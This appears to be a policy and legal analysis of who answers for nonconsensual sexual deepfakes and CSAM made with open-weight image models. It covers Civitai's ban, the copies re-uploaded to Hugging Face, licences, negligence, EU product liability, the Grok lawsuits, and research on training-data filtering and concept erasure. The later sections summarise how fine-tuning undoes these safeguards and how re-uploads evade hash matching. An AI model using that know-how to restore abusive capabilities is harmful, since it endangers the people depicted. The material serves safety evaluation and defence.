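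On 22 May Civitai announced the full ban, which it called "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It said it had to finish the work that week. The company deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, about 50% more than the 33,804 flagged adapters in the January data. New uploads probably account for part of the difference. The new rule was also broader, since it covered fan art of characters played by actors.

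That July, Civitai also blocked visitors from the UK instead of complying with the Online Safety Act. It withdrew Stability AI's main models from its generator and removed fewer than 6,000 mature images made with them or their derivatives. Civitai said the withdrawal and removals were necessary to remain compliant, which shows that a base model's licence can affect a host as well.

### Why payment companies succeeded

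A victim's complaint usually concerned one model, so Civitai could settle it by deleting that file and leave the rest of its business unchanged. The payment companies objected to a whole category of content, and they could stop Civitai from charging customers for its virtual currency and memberships. Civitai couldn't easily bargain with them, because few companies will process card payments for adult sites.

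Card networks put pressure on those companies in turn. Since October 2021, Mastercard has required banks that serve adult websites to confirm that the sites document the consent, age and identity of the people shown. A site with tens of thousands of models made without anyone's consent can't provide those records. The rule may not strictly cover downloadable models, but it still gives banks a good reason to avoid such a site.

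Victims had less leverage through the law than payment companies had. Section 230 protects an American host from many lawsuits over users' uploads, but it doesn't oblige anyone to process the host's payments. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped payments on Pornhub after a newspaper exposé, and the site removed millions of videos from unverified users within days.

Civitai's announcement also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week. These laws probably mattered less than the payment companies' deadline, because the Act's removal duty was still a year away and covers published images, not models. Journalists also deserve some of the credit, since payment companies can only object to what they know about.

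There are good reasons not to rely on pressure from payment companies. They don't hold hearings, and people whose work is removed can't appeal to them. The changes they forced on Civitai removed harmless fan art and depictions of hypnosis along with models that people used for abuse. This pressure also works badly against a host that gives files away. Much of Hugging Face's business comes from companies and researchers with no connection to adult content, so cutting off its payments over a small share of its files would be costly and hard to justify.

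### The deleted models reappear on Hugging Face

Civitai left the banned models available to their uploaders for a short time before deleting them. Users had already begun copying models earlier in May, and a Discord group with hundreds of members moved many of them to Hugging Face, some using software that transferred the files in batches. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 had reappeared there.

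The copies had neutral names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. The reporter used a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names, but changing a single weight changes the hash. Wagner and Cetinic supplied a spreadsheet of the deleted models' names, old addresses and SHA-256 hashes. The reporter looked up models on a website that matched those details to the new locations. The people who had organized the copying ran the website.

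The result is a minimum, because it leaves out copies the website hadn't listed. Hugging Face could have used the same spreadsheet to find identical files itself. Finding altered copies requires other methods, which a later section covers.

But a copy doesn't necessarily break Hugging Face's rules. 404 Media pointed out that the company's policy doesn't expressly forbid models of real people, and that two of the copied models depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might well want to mock. Most of the others depicted female celebrities. Hugging Face didn't answer the outlet's questions, so it is unclear whether the company thought these models were allowed or hadn't checked them.

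Hugging Face has no such excuse for the models in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, published the same month. Dozens had file names that made their sexual purpose clear. One was for making sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager in the samples. It had been online for almost five months, so it was uploaded before Civitai's ban, and the copying campaign doesn't explain everything Hugging Face was hosting.

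A spokesperson told Transformer that staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules, and asked people to report it. The reporters then sent the addresses of every model in their article. By 24 July the company had removed some but not all of them. It hadn't banned the most prolific uploaders, whose accounts still held many similar models. Few complaints are as easy to act on as a journalist's exact list, so a victim reporting one model could reasonably expect a weaker response.

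### Hugging Face's response in 2026

A year later, AI Forensics gave Hugging Face its findings on image-editing Spaces before publishing them and included some of the company's feedback. Besides the weak safeguards described earlier, AI Forensics found Spaces that users had openly set up to undress people, and posts comparing undressing services on price and on how well they preserved the victim's face. Hugging Face could have found these Spaces and posts without new detection technology, because the users who created them had described them plainly.

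In her July letter, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, relayed press accounts of Hugging Face's response. According to those accounts, the company acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said it lacked the technical ability to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform.

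In August, AI Forensics announced a prototype that tests whether a Space can generate NCII, and said it had automatically found Spaces that could. This suggests that Hugging Face could identify risky Spaces and decide whether to restrict them, without filtering the entire platform. It doesn't disprove the company's claim, because testing an application once is much easier than checking every picture it makes.

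Hassan's letter gave the company until 20 August to say how many such Spaces it had found and how many it had removed. No public answer appears to exist, so outsiders can't tell how much its enforcement has improved.

*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported on 30 July that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, had also referred the findings to the European Commission, Pharos and Arcom. Pharos is the French police service for reporting illegal online content, so the referral could lead to a criminal investigation. Arcom regulates broadcasting and online platforms. It would supervise Hugging Face under the Digital Services Act if the company's main European establishment is in France, which seems likely given its Paris office. The Commission was already examining the findings in July, but none of the three appears to have announced a decision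 by early December.

### What terms of service can do in law

Terms of service are a contract between the host and the user. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow the company to remove content whenever it has "a concern", and to close an account without giving a reason. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Terms of Service* shows that this version was still in force in October 2026. This is the most useful thing terms do for a victim, because the host can act within minutes and nobody has to prove that the adapter is illegal. (In the EU, the host must still give the uploader reasons.)

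The terms also require uploaders to have the rights to what they post and to obey the law. If the hobbyist breaks these terms, Hugging Face could sue for breach of contract. It could also use the indemnity clause, which makes users cover claims and legal costs arising from their content. Suppose the woman sued Hugging Face over the adapter and won $100,000. The company would have to pay her, but could then demand the money from the hobbyist. Similar clauses are common on other platforms, including GitHub.

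In practice an indemnity from a hobbyist is worth very little:

- The company has to identify the hobbyist, who may have given a false name and may have no money.
- Hugging Face accepts users from the age of 13, and New York law, which governs the contract, generally lets minors back out of their agreements.
- The company must let the user control the defense and any settlement. It would hardly want an anonymous hobbyist to run its side of a lawsuit about sexual abuse.
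- The clause excludes claims that arise directly from the company's own gross negligence or recklessness, which a victim might well allege if it had ignored repeated warnings.

Another clause limits the company's liability to "any third party" to the fees paid over the previous year, or $50 for a free service. A contract can't normally take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it, so the limit shouldn't affect the woman. But if she opens an account to report the adapter, Hugging Face could argue that she has accepted its terms, including a one-year deadline for related claims and a requirement to sue in New York City. A court might decide that her claim has nothing to do with those terms, but a victim shouldn't have to take that risk to make a complaint.

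Someone harmed by a hosted model can rarely sue the host for failing to enforce its own rules. Under New York law, people outside a contract can enforce it only if it was meant to benefit them, and Hugging Face's terms allow the company to remove content but don't promise that it will. Even a user's claim may fail without such a promise. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a federal court dismissed a subscriber's claim over abuse in chat rooms because AOL had reserved the right to enforce its rules but hadn't accepted a duty to do so. A clearer promise can change the result. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 didn't block Facebook users from suing over an alleged promise to combat fraudulent advertisements.

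Regulators can do more with a platform's rules than victims can. Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires hosts to apply their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately. A host that leaves prohibited models up after someone reports their exact addresses doesn't look diligent, although lawmakers were largely concerned about arbitrary removals. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a false claim about moderation as deception. The agency and Utah brought such a case against Pornhub's operators in 2025 over what they had told users about CSAM and NCII, and the companies settled.

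Platform rules can also be evidence of what a host knew, although a general ban proves little. Every large host bans NCII, and a court that treated the ban as an admission would give hosts a reason to write vaguer rules. Civitai's flags were more specific because they marked individual files as depicting real people, but they didn't show that anyone had made the files for abuse. The list of addresses that Transformer sent to Hugging Face is stronger evidence than either, since it identified particular models and the published article explained how they broke the company's policy. If one of the models left online was illegal, the company would find it very hard to claim that it hadn't known.

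## When does the developer of the base model answer for a fine-tune?

A developer that publishes weights also sets rules, in the accompanying licence. Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion models in August 2022 under the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, which forbids unlawful uses, exploiting or harming minors, and defaming or harassing people. The licence doesn't mention intimate imagery, but someone who makes a fake nude to humiliate a colleague breaches it. The company's newer models come with a stricter policy, which Stability AI extended in 2025 to ban all sexually explicit content. The ban probably explains why Civitai withdrew the models from its generator that July.

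Black Forest Labs published two versions of Flux under different licences in August 2024. Flux.1 dev has a non-commercial licence with use restrictions, and a 2025 revision also requires users to run a content filter or review images before passing them on. The faster Flux.1 schnell is under the Apache 2.0 licence, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software for any purpose. Criminal law still applies to someone who makes abusive images with schnell, but that person hasn't broken the licence.

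Use restrictions don't seem to make much difference to what people do with a model. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) counted search results for ten families of open-weight video models on three Reddit forums for sexual content. Stable Video Diffusion, which had use restrictions, accounted for 46 percent of the results, and Alibaba's Wan 2.x, released under Apache 2.0, which has none, accounted for 40 percent. Search results are a crude measure of use, and most of the content may not depict real people. But Stable Video Diffusion probably would not have ranked first if its restrictions had deterred many people.

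### Can a licence bind a stranger?

To keep its restrictions attached to the weights, Open RAIL-M requires anyone who shares the model, or a derivative of it, to impose the same restrictions on the next person. In the example, the hobbyist should therefore pass the restrictions on to the user along with the adapter.

The developer can hold a user to its licence terms through copyright or contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright as well as break a contract. To claim infringement, the developer must own copyright in the weights. It may not, because copyright normally requires a human author and a training run produces weights automatically. Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract, and a user who got the file from a stranger with no terms attached never agreed to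 one.

No developer appears to have sued anyone for making or sharing an abusive fine-tune in breach of its licence. Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms "effectively unenforceable" once the weights are public. Suing a hobbyist is as unpromising for a developer as for a host, and the lawsuit would draw attention to what the model can do. Asking a hub to delete the file is much cheaper, and developers may have done so privately.

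A company that runs its own service is in a better position to find evidence of misuse. In July, xAI sued a man who it says used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children, as Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. He had used xAI's service, so the company could look for evidence in its own records.

The woman in the example isn't a party to the licence or to a host's terms of service, so she can't normally enforce the licence, and its disclaimers of liability don't bind her.

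### Suing the developer for negligence

To win a negligence claim against the developer of the base model, a person harmed by a fine-tune would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a kind of harm the law compensates. No court appears to have decided such a claim over an open-weight image model. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) examines American law on harmful text from AI models and reports "many roadblocks" to holding anyone liable. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, who wrote it, oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability for developers, and want courts to look closely at how each system works.

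Her claim faces an immediate obstacle because her harm is emotional rather than physical. American courts readily accept a duty not to injure people physically, but most restrict claims for emotional harm alone. English courts require a recognized psychiatric illness, so she would need a diagnosis.

The other problem with duty is that people generally don't have to protect strangers from someone else's deliberate wrongdoing. English law makes exceptions when the defendant created the danger or had control over the wrongdoer. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), the House of Lords held that officers supervising young offenders could owe a duty to the owner of a yacht that some of the offenders damaged while escaping. A developer doesn't supervise the people who download its weights, so the woman would have to argue that the developer created the danger.

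American gun cases suggest how a court might answer. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns, partly because the connection was too remote and the potential claimants too numerous. The developer of a base model could face even more potential claimants, since a fine-tune could be used to make fake explicit images of anyone with a photograph online. A victim's best reply is that the developer, unlike a gun maker, can limit its product's ability to harm her before releasing it, for example by leaving explicit pictures out of the training data.

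Foreseeability is the easiest step for the claimant, at least with recent models. In August 2022 Stability AI could have said that it didn't expect people to target private individuals. DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model a particular face from three to five pictures, came out the following month. By 2025 every developer could see that people were using models to target private individuals. Kamachee and colleagues argue that the pattern is now repeating with video models, and that companies which release capable ones without curating the data or adding safeguards foreseeably contribute to the abuse. But foreseeing misuse isn't enough to make a developer negligent, just as a car maker isn't negligent merely because it knows that some customers will drive drunk.

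She would also have to show that a reasonable developer would have done something else. American courts sometimes use a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is what the precaution costs, P is the probability of harm without it and L is how bad the harm would be. In practice the comparison has to be with the harm that the precaution would prevent, since few precautions prevent all of it. Suppose that filtering the training data would cost $2 million, and that without it the model will lead to 1,000 victims who each suffer $50,000 of harm:

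- If filtering would spare 100 of them, it prevents $5 million of harm, and a developer that skips it is careless.
- If people would quickly restore the missing ability with adapters, and filtering would spare only ten, it prevents $500,000 of harm, and skipping it is reasonable.

The figures are invented, but a real dispute would also depend on how well filtering works, which a later section covers. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is hard for either side to use as evidence. OpenAI filtered its training data, users' requests and the finished images, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used the model to make NCII on a large scale. However, OpenAI also kept the weights private, so nobody can tell how much the filters contributed to this result.

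### Two wrongdoers in between

Even if the developer was careless, the hobbyist and the user both made deliberate choices before the woman suffered any harm. A deliberate wrong by someone else often breaks the chain of causation. American law makes an exception when the defendant's conduct was careless because it exposed others to the risk of that wrong. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock after several burglaries can still be liable for the next one.

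If the developer's mistake was to train on explicit pictures and release the model without safeguards, sexual misuse is the risk that made it a mistake. The developer could argue, as under the AI Act, that its model couldn't depict a particular woman without a hobbyist's adapter. It couldn't argue this about an editing model that can undress anyone in a photograph without an adapter.

She also has to prove which model made the picture, and she may have only a forwarded copy. Some image programs write the model's name or hash into the file, but many social networks remove that information. If she finds the adapter, it can narrow down the possible base models, because an adapter for Flux doesn't work with Stable Diffusion. The best evidence is on the user's computer, and she would probably need the police or a court order to get it.

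Courts have occasionally let claimants sue without identifying which manufacturer harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let women whose mothers had taken a harmful pregnancy drug sue its makers for damages in proportion to their market shares. The pills were interchangeable, but image models have different safeguards, and a claim against their developers would be about those safeguards. The New York court in *Hamilton* refused to apply this approach to guns.

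A developer that loses the argument about identity can still say that the user would have switched to another model if this one had refused. Courts don't normally excuse a defendant because a competitor would have supplied the same thing. But the claimant is complaining about a missing safeguard, so a court might reasonably ask whether the safeguard would have prevented any of the harm to her.

The deliberate wrongs and the proof of origin are therefore the hardest parts of her case, and better evidence could change the answer on both. If the developer's own testers had used the model to undress people in images before its release, or if an earlier version had drawn hundreds of complaints, a court would more readily treat the abuse as the risk that the developer should have guarded against. Advertising can also matter, because a developer that promotes its model as uncensored should expect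 to attract customers who will abuse it.

### Illegal images in the training data

Evidence about a model's training can also emerge long after its release. In 2022 the German nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to web images, with captions, that supplied training data for the early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected of leading to CSAM, of which outside organizations had confirmed 1,008. The suspected entries were roughly one in 1.8 million, which is probably an undercount.

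LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it published a cleaned version after removing 2,236 links. This did not change models already trained on the original. Thiel recommended that hubs stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 if those models lacked safeguards. Runway, which had released version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024, but many people already had copies, and some of them uploaded it again.

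The discovery of CSAM in LAION-5B would help some victims more than others. The woman in the example is an adult, so the dataset's legal pornography is more relevant to her case than the CSAM. A child victim would still have to show that the illegal pictures affected the image of them. Thiel acknowledged that a model might produce such images mainly by combining what it had separately learned about children and about sex, but he thought the illegal pictures probably had some influence, especially where the same victim appeared repeatedly.

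The discovery matters more for what developers knew. Offenses of possessing CSAM usually require some knowledge, and a company that downloaded billions of pictures in 2022 could say it didn't know what a few thousand of them showed. It couldn't say it had no warning, because researchers had found explicit material in an earlier LAION dataset in 2021. A company that trained a new model on an unfiltered copy after December 2023 would have a much weaker excuse. No court appears to have held a developer liable for training on LAION-5B.

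### The EU's new rules on defective products

Under European law, the woman could bring a claim without proving carelessness. The Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Liability for defective products*, Directive 2024/2853, 2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage that defective products cause. She would have to prove the defect, her damage and the causal link between them.

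Member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government hadn't put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). A directive can't normally impose duties on a private company until national law does, so a victim in Austria might have to rely on the old rules in the meantime.

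The new rules cover only products placed on the market after 9 December, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Stable Diffusion and Flux.1 were released well before then. A victim could argue that each download is a separate supply, because EU law applies to each individual item rather than to its design, but it isn't clear that this argument makes sense for identical copies of a file.

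For later models, software counts as a product whether people download it or use it online, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. "Information" is not a product, and the recitals give media files and bare source code as examples. A developer's argument that weights are also just information would probably fail, because weights do their harm when someone runs them, which makes them more like a program than an e-book.

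The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects hobbyists and universities that publish research models, but probably not a company that gives weights away to win customers for its paid service.

Damage includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which under the recitals means harm serious enough that it could require treatment. The woman can claim if she develops post-traumatic stress disorder and a doctor certifies it, but not if she is humiliated and angry without being ill, because a breach of privacy alone doesn't count. In that case she would have to rely on data protection or privacy law.

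### Is a model that obeys defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The developer would say that its model worked perfectly because it drew what the user asked for. One recital supports this argument by describing foreseeable use in terms of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and making a fake nude of a stranger is often unlawful.

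That recital explains only the rule that presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction. The woman has a better argument under another rule, which requires courts to presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. The AI Act's duty to have safeguards against NCII looks like such a requirement, although no court has confirmed it. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with the one at issue, which could include adapters.

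Once she has proved a defect, the developer can't reduce its liability under the directive by showing that a third party's deliberate act contributed to the damage, which would be its best defense in negligence. The recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a security flaw. If her claim is plausible, she can also ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. But she still has to connect the picture to this developer's model.

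### When the modifier becomes the manufacturer

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. If product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial when it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and increases the risk or creates a new one.

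Turning a general image model into a nudification tool fits that description unless the developer's risk assessment predicted exactly this change. In that case, the change isn't substantial, and the person who made it doesn't become the manufacturer. A careful developer could end up with more responsibility than one that never thought about fine-tuning. A court would probably try to avoid that result, but the wording makes this difficult.

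The licence also matters, because a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and every open-weight licence that permits fine-tuning authorises some modifications. On a literal reading, a developer that used Apache 2.0 has consented to an abusive fine-tune, while one that used Open RAIL-M can point to the uses it prohibited. Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to somebody else's component merely by making the connection possible or failing to forbid it, and a court could apply the same reasoning to a licence that grants permission to everyone. Still, this may be the one issue on which a use restriction helps the developer even if it is unenforceable.

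Applied to the example, with a base model released after 9 December, the directive divides responsibility roughly as follows:

| Party | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Developer | Manufacturer, if it supplied the model commercially |
| Maker | Not covered, unless they supply adapters as a business |
| Host | Manufacturer of any generator it offers as its own; otherwise liable only in limited cases |
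| User | Not covered, since they supply nothing |

The directive applies to the party with the most money and the least involvement in the abuse, and leaves the two people who acted deliberately to other laws. If the fine-tune's maker runs a business, they can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product they didn't change. For example, a maker who added only a face could argue that the nudity came from the base model.

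National law still governs claims based on fault. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made such claims easier to prove. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules, about the gaps this left. The parliament's centrist groups disagreed in October about whether to revive the liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

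### Why Grok is an easier target

The lawsuits over sexualized images made by xAI's chatbot Grok involve one group of companies, which developed the model, runs it, and owns X, the social network where many of the images appeared. In January 2026 a woman sued in a California federal court on behalf of everyone Grok had depicted in such images without consent. The complaint in *Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026) calls Grok a "product". Its claims include defective design, negligence, public nuisance and misuse of people's likenesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*.

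The rulings so far are procedural. On 30 July the judge let the women sue under pseudonyms, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable, as Kim (2026) reports in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In late September the judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on whether xAI is liable for the images.

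More cases have followed:

- Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, brought a High Court claim that tests whether a developer answers for images its users generate (Stanciuc (2026), in *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*).
- A proposed class action in August alleged that xAI reuses Grok's abusive images, including CSAM, to train it further (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*).
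- On 18 November the writer and founder of MuslimGirl.com, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, sued over images that included ones removing her hijab (Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026)).
- Later that month two state attorneys general sued several of Elon Musk's companies, alleging that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026)).

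These are all allegations, but they show how much simpler the proof becomes. Al-Khatahtbeh says users typed requests under a photograph she had posted and Grok posted the results there, so there is little doubt about which model made them. She also says she reported the images and the company hid them from her while everyone else could still see them. If that is true, xAI knew about particular pictures and could have removed them, unlike the developer in the five-party example.

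The claim about "spicy mode" could matter even more, because if a jury finds that xAI built a feature to produce nudity, the company can't easily call sexual requests unexpected misuse by strangers. The August case also differs from LAION-5B, where nobody has suggested that the developers set out to collect illegal pictures.

xAI does have one advantage that an open-weight developer lacks, because many of the people suing it have accounts. It sued Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, in Texas, arguing that she broke its terms of service by suing in New York (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*).

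A victory for the Grok plaintiffs would help someone suing a base model's developer over a fine-tune only if the court's reasoning also applied to developers that publish weights and have no further involvement. A ruling that an image generator is defective if it digitally undresses strangers on request could apply to downloaded models too. But it would be of little use to her if the court found xAI negligent for keeping the service running after people complained, because the base model's developer can't disable copies on other people's computers.

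## Which safeguards work once weights are public?

The EU's ban requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and a negligence claim depends on what a careful developer could have done. Applying either test requires knowing which measures work.

Output filters lose most of their value once weights are public, because users can leave them out. Kamachee and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion's filter as trivial to disable. A filter still prevents accidents and still works for people who never change the default settings, but stopping someone who set out to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) requires protection inside the weights.

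### Leaving pictures out of the training data

A developer can leave sexual images, images of children, or both out of the training data. A model trained on both can combine them to generate CSAM even if it has never seen any, so child safety organizations such as Thorn recommend removing images of children from any dataset that also contains adult sexual content. The woman in the example, however, would benefit only if the developer removed the sexual images.

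Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested filtering images of children out of training data. They first compared more than 20 automatic detectors. The best one found 94 percent of the images that showed a child, but it also flagged 35 percent of the images that didn't. On a dataset of billions of images, it would miss millions that show children and discard hundreds of millions that don't.

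They then trained image models from scratch, with and without the flagged images. They couldn't lawfully test for CSAM, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge whether each picture showed one. If a single prompt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n prompts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The filtered models needed only 9 to 12 ordinary prompts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success, so each prompt worked between a fifth and a third of the time. Even if filtering had cut the success rate to one in a thousand, about 3,000 prompts would have been enough, and a computer can run those unattended. Filtering did make the children in the pictures look older, by seven to eight years on average according to raters.

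A short round of fine-tuning removed most of the remaining protection. The filtered models then needed at most one more prompt than the unfiltered ones. When the researchers trained the models to depict particular child actors, filtering made no significant difference.

Better detectors wouldn't solve this. Creţu and colleagues imitated a perfect filter by choosing a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training. No prompt they tried produced the character, but after fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering offers "no protection to open-weight models".

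That is true of anyone willing to fine-tune. Someone who only downloads a base model and prompts it does face an obstacle, though it was small in these tests. But one skilled person can restore the missing ability and upload the result for everyone else, so the value of a developer's filtering depends partly on whether hubs remove such uploads.

Filtering also makes models less useful to lawful users. Of the two filtered models, one had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and both drew mothers as older women. A model that couldn't draw children at all would be useless for illustrating most picture books.

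### Training a model to lose a concept

In concept erasure, a developer trains a finished model further so that it stops producing, say, nudity. This takes less work than starting again with cleaner data. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) found that existing methods mostly suppress the concept without removing the model's representation of it, and that targeted fine-tuning quickly brings it back. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tension between resisting prompts designed to recover the concept and leaving the rest of the model undamaged.

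An erased concept can also return when nobody is trying to restore it. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to erase guns from Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the resulting models on four pictures of a dog. With one well-known method, the failure rate rose from 2 to 24 percent on one test, and from 20 to 51 percent on another that used prompts designed to defeat the erasure. The increases were smaller with their own method, which avoids changing the parts of the model that later fine-tuning tends to preserve. Its failure rate rose from 0 to 6 percent on the first test and from 10 to 16 percent on the second. They acknowledge that no method of this kind, including theirs, is guaranteed to withstand deliberate retraining on the erased concept.

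Some newer methods aim to resist that too. Kamachee and colleagues cite one that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images. However, Creţu and colleagues ran 5,000 steps in 16 minutes on a single graphics card. The setups differ, so the comparison is rough, but resistance to 2,500 steps would delay a determined person very little.

The dog experiment matters for the EU's ban, which requires safeguards to hold unless somebody makes a "significant technical modification". If ordinary hobby use can partly undo an erasure, a developer that tested only the model it released has weak evidence that its safeguard was adequate. It should also test the model after typical fine-tuning.

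### Do companies' choices predict misuse?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that they do. The counts from sexual Reddit forums mentioned earlier come from their study of video deepfakes, first published in December 2025. They also searched three general Reddit forums, Civitai, and an archive of Civitai's models for the same ten model families, each with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face. To roughly adjust for popularity, they divided each family's share of the sexual results by its share of the other results. A ratio of 1 means the family is as popular for sexual content as for everything else.

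On Reddit, Alibaba's Wan 2.x had a ratio of 2.5 and Stable Video Diffusion 1.9, while the other eight were below 1. In the search for models on Civitai and the archive, Stable Video Diffusion's ratio was only 0.9, while LTX-Video's was 2.3, compared with 0.04 on Reddit. Wan accounted for 91 percent of the ordinary finished videos on Civitai and 94 percent of the sexual ones, which is about what popularity alone would produce.

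The researchers also read the developers' technical reports and wrote to all ten. Only two said they had filtered sexual material from the training data: Alibaba, in a single sentence, and CogVideoX's developer, by email. None reported erasing a concept, testing the model after fine-tuning, or giving people limited access first to see how they misused it.

These reports don't predict the ratios very well. Alibaba said it had filtered its data, yet Wan had the highest ratio on Reddit. Mochi 1, whose developer reported no safeguards, had a ratio of 0.05 on both Reddit and Civitai. Wan's ratio may be higher because it makes better videos. Developers may also have taken precautions they didn't report, and the study acknowledges that it therefore can't link particular choices to later harm.

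The study's comparison of three generations of Stable Diffusion is stronger evidence. Stability AI removed adult images from the training data for version 2 but not for version 1, and the company doesn't say what it did for the later SDXL.

| | Search hits for sexual images on Civitai | Fine-tunes tagged as sexual | Sexual fine-tunes per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Over 179,000 | 37,075 | 49 |
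| Version 2 (filtered) | 128 | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Over 300,000 | 19,015 | 69 |

Version 2's unpopularity explains much of this. The figures imply that it had only about 930 non-sexual fine-tunes, compared with roughly 76,000 for version 1, so people also avoided it for lawful purposes. But sexual images fell about 1,400-fold while non-sexual fine-tunes fell about 80-fold, so unpopularity leaves a large difference unexplained. Some users said they had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't produce sexual content. If that was their reason, the filter caused part of the unpopularity, and treating the two as rival explanations would understate the filter's effect.

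Stability AI also changed other things in version 2, and users complained that it was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. More importantly, people who wanted sexual images could keep using version 1. The comparison shows that filtering can make a model unattractive for abuse, but total abuse may hardly have fallen. All these counts also cover sexual content in general, which the study uses as a proxy for NCII.

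Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards can still help when unsafe alternatives exist. They cite research finding that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, and note that many people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill. The piracy analogy supports action by hubs more than filtering by developers, because removing links makes existing files harder to find.

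### Finding harmful files on a hub

A hub that deletes a model can keep its hash and reject the same file if someone uploads it again. This takes very few resources and practically never blocks a different file by mistake. But the match fails after even innocent changes, such as converting the file to another format or merging an adapter into its base model. No one appears to have published a measurement of how many re-uploads hash matching would catch.

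Names and descriptions are the next easiest thing to check. Hawkins and colleagues identified thousands of likeness models this way, and a hub could run the same searches. The weakness is that uploaders write the descriptions. Africa, Heine and colleagues (*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, 2026) surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large hub for the UK's AI Security Institute. Only 21 percent came with a detailed training record, and another 45 percent had little more than the base model, the length of training and a trigger word. A hub can also scan preview pictures for explicit content with ordinary image classifiers, but an uploader can choose innocent ones.

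Keyword searches also flag many harmless files. In a later revision, Kamachee and colleagues report finding more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face in May 2026 by searching for seven terms often associated with NCII and CSAM. Some of the terms are everyday words that fit many lawful models. The search covered only models for sexual content on Civitai, but all image and video generators on Hugging Face. The researchers didn't test the models, and they say a term in a model's name doesn't clearly show its purpose. The results are best treated as a list of files worth inspecting.

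### Classifying an adapter without making a picture

Running a suspicious model to check whether it can generate CSAM can itself be a crime. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation without Generation* that in several jurisdictions, including the United States, trying to generate CSAM is unlawful whatever the tester's purpose and even if the attempt fails. The British power to authorize testers will help only those who receive permission.

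Africa and colleagues instead read the adapter's subject from its weights. In the simplest case, the correction that an adapter makes to a table in the base model is

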